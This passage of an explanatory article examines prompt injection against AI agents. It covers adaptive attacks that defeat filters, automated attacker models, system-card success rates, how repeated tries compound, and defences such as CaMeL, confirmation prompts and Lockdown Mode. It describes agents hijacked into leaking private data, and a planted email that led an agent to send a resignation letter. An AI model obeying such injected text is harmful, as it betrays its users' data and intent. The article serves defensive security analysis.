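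These numbers don't predict how often an attack on ChatGPT would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and gave the automated search each filter's confidence score, which an outsider attacking a commercial chatbot would not normally see. They also warn that the defenses faced different tests, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't make it the best of the group. But the study is hard to dismiss as security marketing, since several of its leading researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

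It strongly supports the fourth step. On a selected group of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. A real attacker gets less feedback but can practice on their own account with the same chatbot the victim uses before sending the victim the finished version. Radware practiced this way with ShadowLeak, revising its email until the attack worked in every repeated test.

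David C advises companies to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right. A vendor that checks these logs may notice someone testing an attack.

Filters are still worth having, and Nasr and colleagues recommend them as a limited part of a larger defense because they stop careless attackers with little effort. Some filters help much more than others. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, an automated attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone. Anthropic's older safeguards reduced the rate only to 7.6%, while a newer set reduced it to 1.4%.

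### Training against a machine that attacks

Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from older research on image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks during training, aimed at the model's current weaknesses, worked better, but the models resisted only the kinds of attack that the training had searched for.

OpenAI does something close to this for the agent in Atlas, its web browser. It trained a language model to write prompt injections and test them in a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent on each injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model revises the text and tests it again several times before finalizing it. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the injections that worked.

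The attacking model can read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users, and this gives it an advantage over outsiders. It found attacks that unfolded over dozens or even hundreds of steps, including strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside researchers had reported. In December 2025 a round of this work led OpenAI to give all Atlas users a newly trained agent.

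This partly answers the argument, because the vendor can search for errors too, with more computing power and a better view of the system. But an attacker needs only one serious error, so the vendor has to find nearly all of them. OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

### Scores in the newest system cards

Anthropic now includes detailed results on prompt injection in its system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a test that the security company Gray Swan built and ran, using attacks that had worked on several models in public competitions. A single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other companies' models, the best was Google's Gemini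 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

The comparison may not be entirely even. Anthropic's models ran with the company's standard blocking classifiers on. These sent about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to an older Claude model, but that model proved about as resistant. The other companies' models ran in their public versions, with whatever protections those include.

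Scores on this test also depend on which attacks it includes. In July, 2.0% of attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model. Gray Swan's results now cover nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains most of the increase, so Opus 5 may not have become weaker.

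A second test in the September card used an attacking program that Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. The program made 200 attempts at each scenario. The "probes" in the table are Anthropic's checks for signs of an injection in incoming material.

| Model (with extended reasoning) | Attempts that worked, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Attempts that worked, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
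|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 on the first test but did much worse on this one. A buyer who saw only the first test's results would pick the wrong model for programming with untrusted files. Anthropic rightly points out that real attackers rarely get to train on the exact situation they will attack, or to try 200 times unnoticed. Even so, the attacking program succeeded in almost half the scenarios with the probes on.

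Browser agents show the largest improvement. In its July card, Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded 3.70% of the time, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8, released about two months earlier. With safeguards, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. That result is still compatible with failures in up to about 2% of similar scenarios, and attackers would look for scenarios unlike those tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September 22, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, although the newer model refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model tested.

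OpenAI and Google have published less. A mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks through connectors, used known attacks and gave a single score. The comparison lists no prompt injection benchmark for Google's Gemini 3 models. Another VentureBeat article says Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet and described its improvement over earlier models without giving attack success rates. Either company's models may resist these attacks better than the published results show, but a single score from tests with known attacks is the kind of evidence that misled the designers of those 12 defenses.

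### What a small success rate means over many attempts

If each try is independent, an attacker using an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of getting in at least once in 100 tries. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%.

Real tries aren't independent, so this calculation can be badly wrong. Suppose that one user in 100 has a setup that always falls for a certain email, while the other 99 have setups that never do. The average success rate is again 1%. But an attacker who picks one user at random and sends the email 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success, because if the first email fails, the rest will too.

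Measured results lie between these extremes. The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the second from VentureBeat and the third from Anthropic.

| Model and test | Success per try | Tries | At least one success | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
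| Fable 5.1, coding, with probes | 2.05% | 200 | 45% of scenarios | 98% |

Repeated attempts helped the attacker in each case, but less than they would if the attempts were independent, because some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost every attempt. In the third row, 22 of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts.

The odds of success can also change from one try to the next. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the tenth try than on the first. But the vendor can also learn from these attempts and block the attack partway through the series, so that every later try fails.

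Attempts against different people are linked too, since they may be using the same model. A thousand clerks who get the same fraudulent letter will each judge it for themselves, but an email that reliably fools a particular model may fool it in a thousand inboxes on the same morning. Anthropic makes this point in its own description of the threat. A low average rate can therefore mean that almost nothing happens for months, and then one text works on many people before the vendor blocks it.

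### Keeping private data, outside text and exits apart

Developers who want to contain the weakness have to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled. They can still prevent data theft if the product never combines outside text, private data and a way to send data out. Leaving out any one of the three is enough, but users lose some useful functions whichever one it is.

Withholding private data is often the easiest safeguard. OpenAI recommends using Atlas's agent in logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't require the user's accounts. For example, an agent comparing washing machines doesn't need to be signed in to the user's email, and if it isn't, a shop's website that takes over the agent can steal much less. This safeguard doesn't work for someone who wants help with the email itself.

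Keeping outside text away from the chatbot works for someone analyzing their own diary, but for few other tasks, since even an inbox is full of other people's writing. The remaining option is to restrict how data can leave, and OpenAI has put much of its effort there.

David C relays a simple version of the rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person would be allowed to do. A stranger who sends an email has no right to search the recipient's files, so a model that has just read that email shouldn't be able to search them either. The rule is easy to remember, but taken literally, it would stop a chatbot from reading a customer's complaint and then looking up that customer's order.

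It also has to last longer than one conversation, because a rule saved in one chat can make the chatbot open the mailbox in another, as ZombieAgent showed. The software must therefore keep track of where text came from, even after storing and reloading it.

### CaMeL and the separation of planning from reading

A design called CaMeL keeps track of this within a task. It comes from *Defeating prompt injections by design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, which David C counts among the first major publications on the approach. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send their travel dates to the hotel in a blog post. CaMeL would handle the request in four stages:

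1. One model sees the user's request and no outside text. It writes a short program that finds the dates in the user's email, finds the hotel's address in the blog post and sends a message.
2. A second model reads the email and the post and extracts the dates and the address. It has no tools, so it can't send or open anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and attaches a record to each value, showing where it came from and who may see it.
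4. Before each action, the software compares those records with a set of rules. It might block the message, or ask the user, if private dates were about to go to an address from an untrusted page.

A hostile comment under the blog post can't add a step to the program, because the first model never reads the comment. It can still make the second model extract the wrong address. Protection then depends on the fourth stage, which works only if someone has written sensible rules for it.

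On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for a system without the defense. That seven-point loss is small compared with the benefit of stopping attacks that no training has reliably stopped. But benchmark tasks have clear goals, and CaMeL is least suited to requests where the plan depends on what the assistant finds. For example, the first model can't plan how to carry out "Do whatever my accountant's email asks" until it has read the email.

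CaMeL also doesn't prevent false answers. If a web page causes the second model to falsely describe a hotel as excellent, the user will see that description. Rules about data leaving the system would not stop this, because no data leaves.

The program can also leak information through its choice of which page to open, as in ZombieAgent, so a strict version of the design has to treat that choice as private too.

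### Asking the user first

When the software can't decide, many of these designs ask the user. ChatGPT does this for some web addresses, and the agent in Atlas asks before certain consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email.

In one of OpenAI's own demonstrations, its attacking model planted an email in a test inbox, and the user then asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent found the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. If the agent had first shown the letter in a confirmation box, almost any user would have stopped it.

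Most stolen data is harder to spot, especially when encoded, and an attacker who knows the user will see the request can make it look routine.

Confirmation also becomes less effective the more often a product asks for it. If an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attack, the user will see an attack about once every 500 days, after approving thousands of harmless requests. Reading that one carefully would take unusual discipline. Asking less often keeps users attentive but lets more actions through without review.

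Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now defaults to an "auto mode" in which a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Unlike human reviewers, the classifier isn't subject to fatigue. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to defeat both this classifier and the probes on incoming text "independently". Two layers are surely better than one, but Nasr and colleagues got past several defenses stacked together, and text that causes one model to misclassify an action as routine may well do the same to another.

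### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's strictest form of containment for ordinary customers, switches off or restricts the features that could carry data out. Its protection therefore doesn't depend on anyone's judgment during a chat or on whether the model has been fooled.

OpenAI released the mode in stages, so sources give two launch dates. It became available to organizations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans on February 13, 2026. On June 4, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves. People with a personal account can turn it on under "Security" in the settings. In an organization, an administrator creates a role with the mode switched on and assigns that role to selected staff.

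The mode restricts live browsing, web images, agent mode, Deep Research, file downloads and live connectors. It also restricts network access for programs in Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and code.

That list includes much of what people pay for. A journalist could still have ChatGPT edit a sensitive draft or discuss an uploaded document, but couldn't have it spend half an hour researching the story or fill in a records request on a government website.

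An organization's administrators can make exceptions to Lockdown Mode by choosing which connected apps, and which actions within each app, remain available. A hospital might let ChatGPT read a calendar but not create events, since an invitation to an outsider could contain private data. Exceptions make the mode more usable, but each one could let data leak again, and the administrator has to recognize which ones do.

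OpenAI says most users don't need the mode and suggests it for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations. For everyone else, it introduced "Elevated Risk" labels, which mark some features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex that carry risks the industry hasn't fully dealt with. For example, a label appears when a programmer gives Codex access to the internet. The labels don't block anything, and OpenAI plans to remove each one when it judges the feature safe enough for general use.

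Lockdown Mode doesn't stop prompt injection itself. A stored copy of a hostile page contains the same hostile text as the live one, so ChatGPT could still give a false summary. Such a setting can block only the data leak routes that its designers know about, as Check Point's popup attack showed.

### Better models or firmer limits

Some people at AI companies think better models will make the remaining risk acceptable. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whom Willison quotes, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found this more exciting than its other scores. In its March 2026 post comparing ChatGPT to a customer service agent, OpenAI predicts that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person does, but adds that using one won't always be practical or affordable.

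They cite the trend in test results, which is good evidence that training has some effect. The success rate of attacks on a browser agent fell from almost a third to less than 4% within about two months.

It is less clear that intelligence is responsible for the resistance. On the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, and 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. If resistance came with ability, the order would be reversed. A likelier explanation is specific training against prompt injection, which has to be repeated for each new model and each new kind of attack.

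The other position is that only limits outside the model are reliable. David C takes roughly this view. He recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model and warns customers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. The evidence for this position is the record of broken defenses and the history of SQL injection, which became rare only after years of breaches led to safer designs.

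That history doesn't transfer perfectly, because limits on a chatbot take away things users would miss, which the fix for SQL injection did not. The limits also fail when designers overlook a route by which data can leave or allow careless exceptions. Nobody has yet run a design like CaMeL on a mass-market chatbot and published the results.

How much risk is tolerable depends on what the model can access. Suppose a malicious email succeeds against one in 1,000 inboxes connected to a chatbot, and an attacker sends it to a million of them. It would work on about 1,000 people. If the email can only put a bad link in a summary, that is a nuisance comparable to ordinary spam, but if it can take tax records and medical letters, it is a serious breach despite the low success rate.

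The case for limits is stronger for theft of that kind. Blocking the routes by which data can leave works even against attacks worded in ways nobody has thought of yet, while a trained model has to recognize the attack. Better models matter most for harms that don't require data to leave, such as a false summary or a planted belief about someone's health. Some uses may be too risky even with both defenses. David C writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. A lawyer whose inbox holds other people's secrets might reasonably decide not to connect it to a chatbot.
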